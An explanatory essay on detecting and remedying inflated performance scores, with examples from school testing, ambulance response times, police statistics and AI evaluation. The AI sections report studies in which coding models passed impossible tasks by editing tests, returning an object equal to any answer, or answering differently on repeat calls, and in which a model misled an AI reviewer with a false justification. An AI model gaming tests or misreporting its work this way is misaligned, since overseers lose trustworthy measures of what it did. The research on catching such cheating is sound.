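If the two trends match, the gain is probably real for the skills that both tests cover. But the tests may share a format that teachers coach for, and both may omit material that teachers have stopped teaching. The audit measure can come under pressure too. Ho and Polikoff describe NAEP as low-stakes but "not no-stakes", because governments care how their state compares with others. When Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose in 1998, critics asked whether the state had left out too many pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998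 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported.

### Suspicious answers and bunched times

If there is no audit measure, or the suspicion is about individual classrooms too small for one, an analyst can still look for tampering in existing data. People who change records often leave patterns that honest work rarely produces.

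In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had cheated on multiple-choice tests in Chicago's public schools. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then rose little or fell in the next. When pupils have really learned more, most of the gain should last, but altered answers stop helping once the pupils move to an honest teacher. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

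Either sign can have an innocent explanation. A class might have had a bad day in the second year, and pupils who learned a topic from the same teacher may make the same mistakes. But among honest classes, the two signs should be largely unrelated. If 5% of classes show an extreme jump and fall, and 5% have extremely odd answers, only about 0.25% should show both by chance, or 1 class in 400. A much larger share is evidence of cheating, even though the analyst can't be sure that each of those classes cheated.

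Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as one would expect if pressure caused it.

In the spring of 2002, Chicago's school system retested more than 100 classrooms, which let Jacob and Levitt check their method (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2003). Scores fell sharply in the classes where the method had identified likely cheating. Classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random. Anyone who treated every large gain as suspicious would therefore have accused some of the city's best teachers.

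Even a good method makes mistakes when it is used on thousands of classes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 classes cheat and the method catches 80% of them, or 40 classes. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 950, or 9 or 10 classes, almost a fifth of the flagged classes are innocent. A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a teacher, though it is a good reason to retest the class.

A class with ordinary answers may still have an inflated score. Someone who changes a few scattered answers, or gives pupils an extra ten minutes, may leave no unusual pattern. Coaching won't show up, because the pupils answer the questions themselves. This is why Jacob and Levitt's estimate is a minimum.

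If a reward depends on reaching a threshold, an even simpler test is to look for results bunched just inside it. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) examined how often each response time occurred. Beyond the most common times, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly, with no sudden change at eight minutes. Some services had a spike just before eight minutes and far fewer responses just after it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their times to bring them under the limit.

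Suppose a service answers 1,000 such calls and really reaches 700 of them (70%) in time. Judging by the numbers on either side, about 90 responses should take between seven and eight minutes and about 80 between eight and nine. The records show 150 and 20, which is 60 too many just below the limit and 60 too few just above it. This suggests that someone recorded about 60 late calls as on time, which would raise the reported figure from 70% to 76%, just enough to meet the target.

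A spike shows that the threshold affected the recorded times, but it can't show on its own that anyone falsified them. Crews might drive faster when they have 30 seconds left, or a dispatcher might divert an ambulance to a call that is about to miss the limit. Those patients really do get help sooner, though others may wait longer as a result. Comparing the reported times with a record that staff can't easily edit, such as the vehicle's location data, can help distinguish these changes from falsification.

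Rounding can cause a false alarm. People who write down times by hand often round to whole minutes, which produces a spike at eight minutes even without a target. If there are similar spikes at six, seven and nine minutes, or the spike at eight existed before the target, rounding is the more likely explanation.

The absence of a spike rules out only small adjustments near the threshold. If a service starts the clock a minute late on every call, the whole curve shifts left and stays smooth. A service could also classify hard-to-reach calls as less urgent, so they never enter the figures.

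### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

Another way to detect manipulation is to set a task that is impossible without it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with AI models that write software. In an ordinary coding benchmark, a model receives a written description of what a program should do, and automatic tests check the result. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests so that they contradict the description. For example, if a correct program should turn 2 into 4, the altered test might require 5.

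They made two versions of each task. In one, they changed a single expected answer. In the other, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so that the program had to produce both 4 and 5 from the same input. The main instructions told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. A model that follows these instructions should therefore pass none of the tasks.

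Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and cheating was common on these. GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated much less on tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, passing only 2.9% of those with one changed answer.

Some models edited the tests. Others left the tests alone, as instructed, but found another way to pass. GPT-5 wrote a program that returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote one that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

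A pass is strong evidence of a shortcut only if the task is impossible. An AI model had written the altered tests, so Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tests by running them on the original correct solution and on the unchanged program. If either passed, they removed the task. This eliminated 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, and left 349 tasks of each type. Without this check, some passes that looked like cheating would have come from mistakes in the benchmark. They couldn't do this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which had no standard solutions.

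It can also be unclear how a model interpreted its instructions. One prompt included instructions to follow the description and to "pass all tests", which conflict if the tests are wrong. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. Even without the request to pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time until the instructions also covered what to do about flawed tests.

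So a cheating rate describes a model working under particular instructions, with particular tools. The 76% shows that GPT-5 would often take a shortcut when honest work couldn't succeed, which is a good reason to check its ordinary SWE-bench passes. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of those passes were dishonest, because an ordinary task usually has an honest solution, and a model that finds it doesn't need a shortcut.

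A low cheating rate on impossible tasks can understate how much a model cheats. If a model passes none of 349 impossible tasks, its true rate on similar tasks could still be almost 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is about 3/349). It might also cheat more when an honest solution is difficult but possible, or it might have behaved better because it recognised the test. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder problems, but models cheated most on the impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because a shortcut also requires some understanding of the program.

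The same idea works for other metrics. A company that pays its agents for each problem they solve could place a few test calls about a fault it knows nobody can fix yet. If an agent marks one of these calls as solved, the record is wrong. The company would still have to listen to the call, because the agent may have honestly misunderstood the problem.

### Observed cheating rates

Impossible tasks show what a model will do in an artificial situation, but finding out how often it cheats on ordinary tasks requires reading the record of what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated computer system, and some models took shortcuts that the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every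 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested tried to cheat, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

A rate like this depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model, and running the same tasks more times doesn't change that. Suppose a tester runs a model equally often in each of 25 scenarios. If the model always cheats in one of them and never in the other 24, its rate is 4%, but the rate could be much lower or higher on a different set of 25. The rate also doesn't show how much cheating has inflated the model's scores on other benchmarks, which may have more or fewer shortcuts.

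Observed cheating rates also depend on how good the reviewers are. Reading thousands of long records is slow, so developers often give the job to another AI model. Zhong and colleagues tested two such reviewers on runs they already knew involved cheating. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the reviewer accepted Claude Opus 4.1's claim that it was keeping a program compatible with older versions, although the change contradicted the task.

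Suppose a reviewer catches half of all cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 10% of runs, the reviewer flags 0.5 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 6.8% of all runs. If the model never cheats, the reviewer still flags 2%. A low observed rate can therefore hide much more cheating or consist entirely of mistakes. When NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records for agents that had used information they weren't supposed to have, people confirmed each successful case. This removes most of the false alarms, but it doesn't find the cases the search missed, as NIST acknowledges.

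Measuring how much cheating has inflated a score requires reviewing only the runs that passed. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on 10 of those, its score without cheating would be between 50 and 60, because it might have solved some of the 10 anyway. If the reviewers catch only half of the cheating, another 10 passes could also involve cheating, which lowers the bottom of the range to 40.

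Rerunning the tasks without the shortcut can narrow that range, but removing it may also make honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also lost some of their legitimate success on the ordinary benchmark, since programmers normally use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored that success, but they could still write programs that recognise a test and return the expected answer.

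## Choosing a remedy for an inflated score

The right remedy depends on how pressure inflated the score. If the winners were just lucky, measuring them again is enough. If people moved their effort to whatever counts toward the score, the manager can weaken the reward or make it harder to predict what will count. If someone altered the records, the manager has to give control of the records to someone else. Most of these remedies have drawbacks, and some make matters worse.

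### Lowering the stakes

The simplest remedy is to attach less money or punishment to the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this can be worthwhile even if people then work less hard. Economists had mostly studied workers with a single task, but when a job has several tasks, a bonus affects which of them gets the effort as well as how hard someone works. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may do less to encourage curiosity or good writing.

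Support agents have a similar choice. Suppose they divide their effort between calls, which customers rate, and writing up faults so that engineers can fix them, which nobody counts. Call these efforts x and y, and let b be the bonus for each unit of x. An agent chooses x and y to maximise

b·x + 6(x + y) − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

The 6 is the satisfaction agents get from doing either task properly, so they do some of both even without a bonus. The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it they do, and the last term makes effort on one task add to the tiredness from the other. An agent's best choice is x = 4 + 4b/3 and y = 4 − 2b/3. Suppose also that good calls are worth little if nobody fixes the faults, and that fixing faults is worth little if the calls are bad, so that the value of the service is x times y.

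| Bonus (b) | Effort on calls (x) | Effort on write-ups (y) | Value of the service (xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, but with a bonus of 3, agents put twice as much effort into calls as with no bonus, and the service is no better. With a bonus of 6, they stop writing up faults.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus subtracts the value of the uncounted effort displaced by an extra unit of counted effort from the value of that extra unit. Here each extra unit of x displaces half a unit of y, so the best bonus is about 0.86. This is less than 1.5 because the formula also accounts for the agents' own effort. If the score is noisy and agents dislike risk, the best bonus is even smaller.

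The case for a fixed wage is strongest when an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. With any bonus for the counted task, the worker then does better by spending every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the uncounted task is essential, the best contract of this type has no bonus, even when the counted task is easy to measure.

This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus. If agents took no satisfaction in their work, they would do no work for a fixed wage. The result can also reverse if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, if writing up faults made the next call easier, a bonus for calls would increase both.

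A company can sometimes avoid the trade-off by splitting the job. It could pay call handlers a bonus and have a separate team write up the faults for a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping tasks this way, with the easily measured ones in one job and the rest in another. But this only works if the tasks can be separated, and the call handler who spoke to the customer may be the only person who understands the fault.

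It is also hard to keep the stakes low. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a UK phonics check designed to find young pupils at risk of falling behind in reading. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. A manager who promises that a score is only for feedback should probably also decide who can see it.

### Limiting how hard anyone optimises the score

Another option is to keep the reward but limit how far anyone pushes the score. The best evidence for this comes from AI, where researchers can optimize for a score in small steps and check quality after each one.

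A reward model is an AI model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Developers heavily optimize language models to earn high scores from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this optimization affects the scores. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the answers' true quality. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models.

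They then optimised answers against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from what the original model would write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n increases. The curves that fitted best were

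best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score. Roughly, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1, when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers, almost 150 times as many, raises d to 3 but lowers the gain to 0.75.

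One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The proxy's favourite of 10 answers was "A sponge". Its favourite of 100 was a description of a tornado, which got a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. (With 30,000 answers it picked a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect judge of riddles either.)

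Ordinary noise can't easily explain the fall. If the noise were independent and bell-shaped, selecting on the proxy would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues think the proxy goes wrong on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the answers are very long.

Proxies with more parameters or more training data were more robust. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from the original. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so a stronger model might not follow the same curves.

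Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, though another simple curve fitted about as well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when an AI judge marks answers against a checklist, or rubric. They trained a model on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a judge that cost 20 times as much marked the model's answers to a different set of questions. The expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%.

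The main revision is a rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons therefore support at most about ten times as many answers. The achievable gain also rises slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

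Their experiments fit this rule well, but for the smallest proxy a gain proportional to ln M fits almost as well, so the exact formula is still uncertain. The experiments do rule out a gain proportional to M. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model instead of people.

The score continues to rise after the peak, so it can't show when to stop. The safest way to find the peak is to take an audit measure regularly, as Yang and colleagues did. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a warning sign that takes less work to measure. They had a model write answers with the checklist in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main training runs, this figure peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave the highest marks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025)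 argues that a reward model's accuracy matters most among the very best answers. If that is right, an auditor with a small budget should check more of the top-scoring answers than a random sample would include.

The usual way to limit how hard people optimise a score is to reward them for reaching a standard and offer nothing for going beyond it. This removes the reason to push the score from very good to perfect. But people just below the standard still have a strong reason to cheat, as the ambulance services did, and those above it can relax. A cap can also turn into a goal. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may now be more tired than before.

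Another possible remedy is to limit the number of attempts. When Zhong and colleagues let AI models resubmit their programs after seeing which tests had failed, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

### Secret items, random checks and rules chosen afterwards

People can't easily tailor their work to a question they haven't seen. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a written description of a program and a set of visible tests that each checked one feature. They withheld other tests that combined those features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of gaming. Some of it may have another cause, since getting features to work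 together is harder than building them one at a time. Either way, the hidden tests were a better measure of whether the programs worked.

Secrecy works best when people know the goal but not the test items. Pupils who have the syllabus but not the exam questions have a reason to learn the whole subject, but without the syllabus they wouldn't know what to study. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective over time, because people compare notes and work out what earned a reward. A secret test is therefore most useful the first time, and the examiner needs a new one for each exam. Secrecy can also shift the cheating to the people who know the secret, especially if their own jobs depend on the results.

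The main objection to secrecy is fairness. Someone who loses a bonus because of a secret formula can't check whether the company applied it correctly, and in some settings the law requires openness. This problem is serious for secret formulas but much less so for secret questions, because an examiner can publish the questions and the marking scheme after the exam.

Random checks let a manager publish the rules without revealing which work will be checked. Suppose an agent gains £5 by marking an unsolved problem as solved and loses £50 if a reviewer finds out. If reviewers check 5% of calls at random, the expected loss is £2.50, so cheating pays. It stops paying once they check more than 10%. A larger penalty would also deter cheating, but anyone wrongly accused would lose more.

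Yang and colleagues tried something similar with checklists. At each training step they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. On science questions, the expensive judge's score for their largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without this method, and still fell 16.4 points when they dropped half the criteria. The peak hardly changed. For their smallest model, dropping half the criteria did not change the average score late in training on medical questions.

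Dropping criteria at random works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If two criteria reward tidy formatting and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Giving the pair a single 50% chance of being dropped together removes the reward for formatting half the time. A manager who picks survey questions at random would have the same problem if most of the questions were about friendliness.

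Random rules can be unfair because two people who did equally good work may get different rewards. They can also weaken motivation by making the link between effort and reward less clear. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the unfairness by marking all answers to a question against the same randomly selected criteria at each step. A company could draw one set of criteria each month and apply it to everyone.

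Manheim also suggests choosing the metric after the work is done, so that the evaluator can see attempts at gaming and ignore or punish them. This is the riskiest of the three remedies, because an evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the results can choose them to favor a friend. The feedback also comes late, so people learn less from it. As safeguards, Manheim suggests publishing a list of possible measures in advance, allowing the evaluator only to drop some or change their weights, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome. A random draw with odds published beforehand would remove the evaluator's discretion, but also the ability to respond to gaming.

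### Combining several measures

If one measure is easy to game, a manager might average several. This helps a lot when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each measure has a typical error of 10 points. The average of k measures has a typical error of

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two measures. With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), four measures reduce the error to 5 points and 100 reduce it to 1. If ρ is 0.5, four measures reduce it to 7.9 points, and even 100 only get it down to 7.1.

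*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for reward models under optimisation. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, averaging more models brings the outcome closer to what the true reward would have produced. But developers often build reward models from the same base model, and these tend to share errors that averaging can't remove.

Optimising for several measures worsens the mistakes they share, because it favours whatever raises all of them at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI models judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined score was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, just as it had with one judge.

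Looking for disagreement between the judges wouldn't solve this, because disagreement can reveal an error that one judge makes but not one that they all make (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). A shared error can also pass into the model they are training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a grader doubted a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse questions it could have answered. Using a jury of graders with the same doubt didn't prevent this.

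How the measures fail matters more than how many there are. A support desk that adds an email survey to its text survey has two scores that a voucher can raise. It would do better to count how many customers call back about the same problem within a week, because a voucher doesn't fix the problem. Agents could game that count too, perhaps by telling customers to wait a fortnight before calling again, but they would need a different trick. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating on tests.

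Each extra measure adds work, because someone has to collect the data and figure out how people might game the measure. Staff with a dozen indicators also may not know which to work on.

### Moving verification out of reach

When people can alter the score directly, the best remedy is usually to prevent that. An ambulance service can take arrival times from the vehicles' location data, and a support desk can have another department send the survey. Neither change affects how much help anyone gives, so this remedy has fewer side effects than most.

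Restricting access stops only the cheating that requires it. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, many of which didn't involve changing the tests. Hiding the tests blocks most of those tricks too, but makes honest work harder.

Giving a model an honest alternative to cheating can also help. When Zhong and colleagues told models that they could stop and ask for human help if a task contained an error, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The same approach should work for people, because an agent who can mark a problem as "not fixable yet" without losing a bonus has less reason to mark it as solved.

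### When a more precise target backfires

A common response to gaming is to tighten the definition of what counts, and this often helps. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science checklists with either a weak AI judge or a strong one. At each checkpoint, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of these new marks. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

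But accurate marking doesn't help with what the checklist leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained on medical questions using the strong judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the checklist. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete than the original's, but almost three points less concise and nearly one point less accurate.

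One possible reason is that about 90% of the marks on the checklists were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model that is good at following such a list can keep adding material, some of which will be wrong.

The experiment shows that a score can become more accurate by its own rules while the model that optimises it gets worse. This doesn't mean that vague targets or careless judges are better. The models that learned from the weak judge declined about twice as much in overall quality on medical questions, and more than that on science. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't compare detailed checklists with looser ones, and their evidence on the cause is only correlational.

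Managers can get into the same trouble by adding a new rule for every trick. Suppose a school counts the hours teachers spend in class, and they respond by preparing fewer lessons. The school could require a set number of hours for preparation, then another for meeting colleagues, and so on. Manheim objects that each new requirement leaves teachers less free to do what would help their pupils most. It also gives a teacher who only wants to satisfy the rules a more exact list of what to do. If the list keeps growing, it may be better to go back to a smaller bonus.

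## Testing whether a steady score still means the same thing

The support desk's rating could stay at 60 for five years while the quality of its help changes a lot. Weakening the bonus may not prevent this, because it can happen even when nobody is trying to raise the score. The manager has to check periodically whether a 60 still means what it used to, and the right check depends on what might have changed.

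### How the meaning of a score changes

A score may hold steady because the people it covers have changed. Van Thiel and Leeuw mention Belgian welfare services that skipped difficult clients in favour of easy ones. Suppose a job centre finds work for 80% of its qualified clients and 40% of its unqualified ones. If it has equal numbers of each, its success rate is 60%. Five years later it finds work for only 70% of the qualified clients and 30% of the unqualified ones, but three-quarters of its clients are now qualified, so the rate is still 60% (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30).

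The centre has become worse at helping both groups, but a change in its mix of clients hid the decline. That change is gaming if the centre turned unqualified people away to protect its figures, and decay if the town became better educated. In both cases, recalculating the rate with the old mix of clients gives 50% and exposes the decline.

A test or survey can also start to give different scores for the same level of ability or satisfaction, even if nobody edits it. A question about writing a cheque gets harder once most pupils have never seen one, and a question gets easier if it leaks. Respondents can change their standards too, as customers do when they learn from apps that any rating below the top one counts as a complaint.

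The world can also change what the target requires. *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (Meyer, 2002) gives the example of a charity's fundraising thermometer. If pledges reach $500,000 midway through a $1 million campaign, the organisers can be fairly confident of reaching the goal because they know how earlier campaigns went. If they had doubled or tripled the goal that year, past campaigns would be a much poorer guide.

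### How indicators run down

In 1994 the management researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that most performance measures "run down" as organisations use them. The differences between good and bad performers shrink until the measure is barely useful for telling them apart. In *Finding performance* (2002), Meyer calls this the "use-it-and-lose-it principle" and gives examples including baseball batting averages, nuclear power and ratings of new cars. Meyer and Gupta described four processes that cause this decline.

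| Process | What happens | What an audit would find |
|---|---|---|
| Positive learning | People get better at the work and the weakest catch up | Quality has risen and the differences have shrunk |
| Perverse learning | People learn to raise the score without doing better work | Quality has not risen with the score |
| Selection | The organisation replaces poor performers with better ones | Quality has risen, mainly because different people do the work |
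| Suppression | The organisation ignores or withholds differences that persist | The differences are still there |

Perverse learning is another name for gaming, so the tests for gaming apply to it. Meyer thinks the causes of running down are often impossible to distinguish, which is true for someone who has only the scores. But a manager can use an audit to tell perverse learning from positive learning, and following the agents who stayed can help separate positive learning from selection.

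Suppression has little to do with the measure itself. Meyer and Gupta give the example of New York City, where schools' test results varied widely and some administrators wanted to report them in a way that would have made the schools much harder to tell apart. The remedy for suppression is to publish the results.

When positive learning or selection raises the average, the desk has improved, but the scores can become less reliable for ranking agents. With the reliability of 0.8 used earlier, an agent who scores 10 points above the average has an estimated true lead of about 8 points. If training helps the weakest agents catch up until half of the remaining variance is noise, the estimate falls to about 5. At the extreme, everyone scores near the top, as AI models now do on many benchmarks, and the ranking is mostly luck.

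Metrics don't always run down. Meyer and Gupta found that turmoil in commercial banking interrupted the process, presumably because bankers couldn't rely on what they had learned in calmer years.

### When the score understates the work

Decay can also make good work look bad. Van Thiel and Leeuw report that the share of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell even though the police caught more offenders, partly because more of those offenders had acted in groups. Suppose the police solve 40 of 100 recorded crimes and catch one offender for each. If they later solve 36 of 100 but catch an average of 1.5 offenders per solved crime, the clear-up rate falls from 40% to 36% while the number of offenders caught rises from 40 to 54.

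Wiebrens, who co-wrote the study behind this case and worked for the prosecution service, later proposed a replacement. *Celdagen zeggen meer over doelmatigheid politie* ("Cell days say more about police efficiency", 2002) weights each suspect by the average sentence for the offence, so that serious crimes count for more. It converts fines and community service into days in a cell. A rape suspect counts for 550 days and a suspect in a serious assault for about 61.

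The weights make a large difference. In 2001 the Amsterdam police brought in 3.5 suspects for each unit of budget, well below the national average of 4.2. But their cases were the most serious in the country, and with the weights they scored slightly above average, at 254 days per unit compared with 248.

The new measure also reflects badly on the police. Between 1996 and 2001, the weighted total for the whole country rose by 3%, while the number of budget units rose by 17%. Each unit therefore produced 12% less, and Wiebrens concluded that productivity had fallen sharply. This doesn't contradict the earlier case, since the police can catch more offenders and still deliver less for the money, and the first study came out in 1999, before this period ended. But it shows the risk of discarding a bad indicator and assuming that performance was fine all along.

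The weighted measure also leaves out some work, such as helping victims. The police may have been doing more of this, but Wiebrens found hardly any national data on it.

### Repeating the audit

The most direct test for decay is to compare the score with an audit measure more than once. Suppose reviewers at a large support desk grade the calls of 30 randomly chosen agents, then do the same with another 30 two years later, and the correlation between their grades and the customers' ratings falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

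To find out whether chance could explain this, the manager first converts each correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a standard step that makes the errors roughly bell-shaped. This turns 0.8 into 1.10 and 0.4 into 0.42. The standard error of the difference depends only on the number of agents, n, in each sample:

z = (1.10 − 0.42) / √(1/(30 − 3) + 1/(30 − 3)) ≈ 2.5

If the real correlation hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap this large only a little over 1% of the time. With 10 agents in each sample, z would be about 1.3, and chance would produce a z at least that large about a fifth of the time. Small changes are much harder to detect, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would give a z of 2 only with about 150 agents in each sample.

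The correlation can also fall because the agents have become more alike, since the same noise then hides smaller differences, so even a clear fall doesn't prove that the ratings have lost their meaning. The manager should also plot the ratings against the audit grades and compare the slopes, meaning how many points the rating rises for each extra point of audited quality. The table shows three ways the correlation can fall from 0.8 to 0.4, assuming for now that the audit grades are accurate.

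| Case | Spread of real quality | Slope | Scatter around the line | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Agents become more alike | 3.3 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Ratings respond less to quality | 10 | 0.33 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Ratings become noisier | 10 | 1 | 22.9 | 0.4 |

A company could make its agents more alike by training or dismissing the weakest ones. The ratings would still measure quality as well as before, but they'd be less useful for ranking the agents. If the extra noise comes from customers replying less often, collecting more replies will fix it. Only the fall in the slope means each point of real quality now adds less to the score.

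Slopes can mislead too, especially when the agents are similar in quality. With 30 agents, the slope's standard error is about 0.14 when the spread of quality is 10, but 0.43 when it is 3.3, so a manager with a uniform team may not be able to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.33. Reviewers' mistakes flatten the slope, and they flatten it more in a uniform team. If the reviewers' grades are typically off by 3.3 points, a true slope of 1 will look like 0.9 in a varied team and 0.5 in a uniform one. Asking two reviewers to grade the same calls separately would show roughly how large these mistakes are.

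In the simplest kind of decay, customers start adding the same amount, say 10 points, to every rating. This changes neither the correlation nor the slope, so the manager should also check whether the average rating at each audit grade has changed. If agents with an audit grade of 60 used to have an average rating of 60 and now average 70, a given rating stands for worse help than it did.

### Checking individual questions

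If a test has many questions, an analyst can also check it without an audit. The analyst compares how often pupils in different years got one question right, looking only at pupils who did equally well on the rest of the test. Suppose that among pupils who got 30 of the other 39 questions right, 70% could answer the question about cheques ten years ago and only 45% can now. The question has drifted, because it has become harder for pupils who do just as well on the other questions.

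Analysts make the same comparison between groups, such as boys and girls or speakers of different languages. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) calls a mismatch between groups differential item functioning. It means that people with the same real ability have different chances of giving a certain answer because they belong to different groups. A test has measurement invariance if it gives the same results for people who are really alike, whatever their group or the year. In the earlier equation, S = a·T1 + G + e, this requires both a and G to stay the same. If only a stays the same, the analyst can still compare the gaps between pupils within each year, but a rise in the average might have come from G.

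This check can find drift that doesn't show in the total. Suppose five questions leak, and a typical pupil's chance of getting each one right rises from 60% to 90%. Five others go out of date, and the chance for each falls from 60% to 30%. The average mark stays the same, because the pupil gains 1.5 marks on the first five and loses 1.5 on the others. But a pupil who never saw the leaked questions loses 1.5 marks.

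An analyst who tests 40 questions at the usual 5% threshold will flag about two by chance, even if none has changed in difficulty. And a question that really has become harder or easier may not be faulty. If pupils find fractions harder because schools have stopped teaching them, and the test is meant to cover fractions, the lower marks are correct and deleting the question would hide a real decline.

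More seriously, comparing questions with each other can't reveal a change that affects all of them equally. If customers start rating every question on a survey more generously, the answers still fit together and the survey looks stable. Detecting that change requires evidence from outside the survey.

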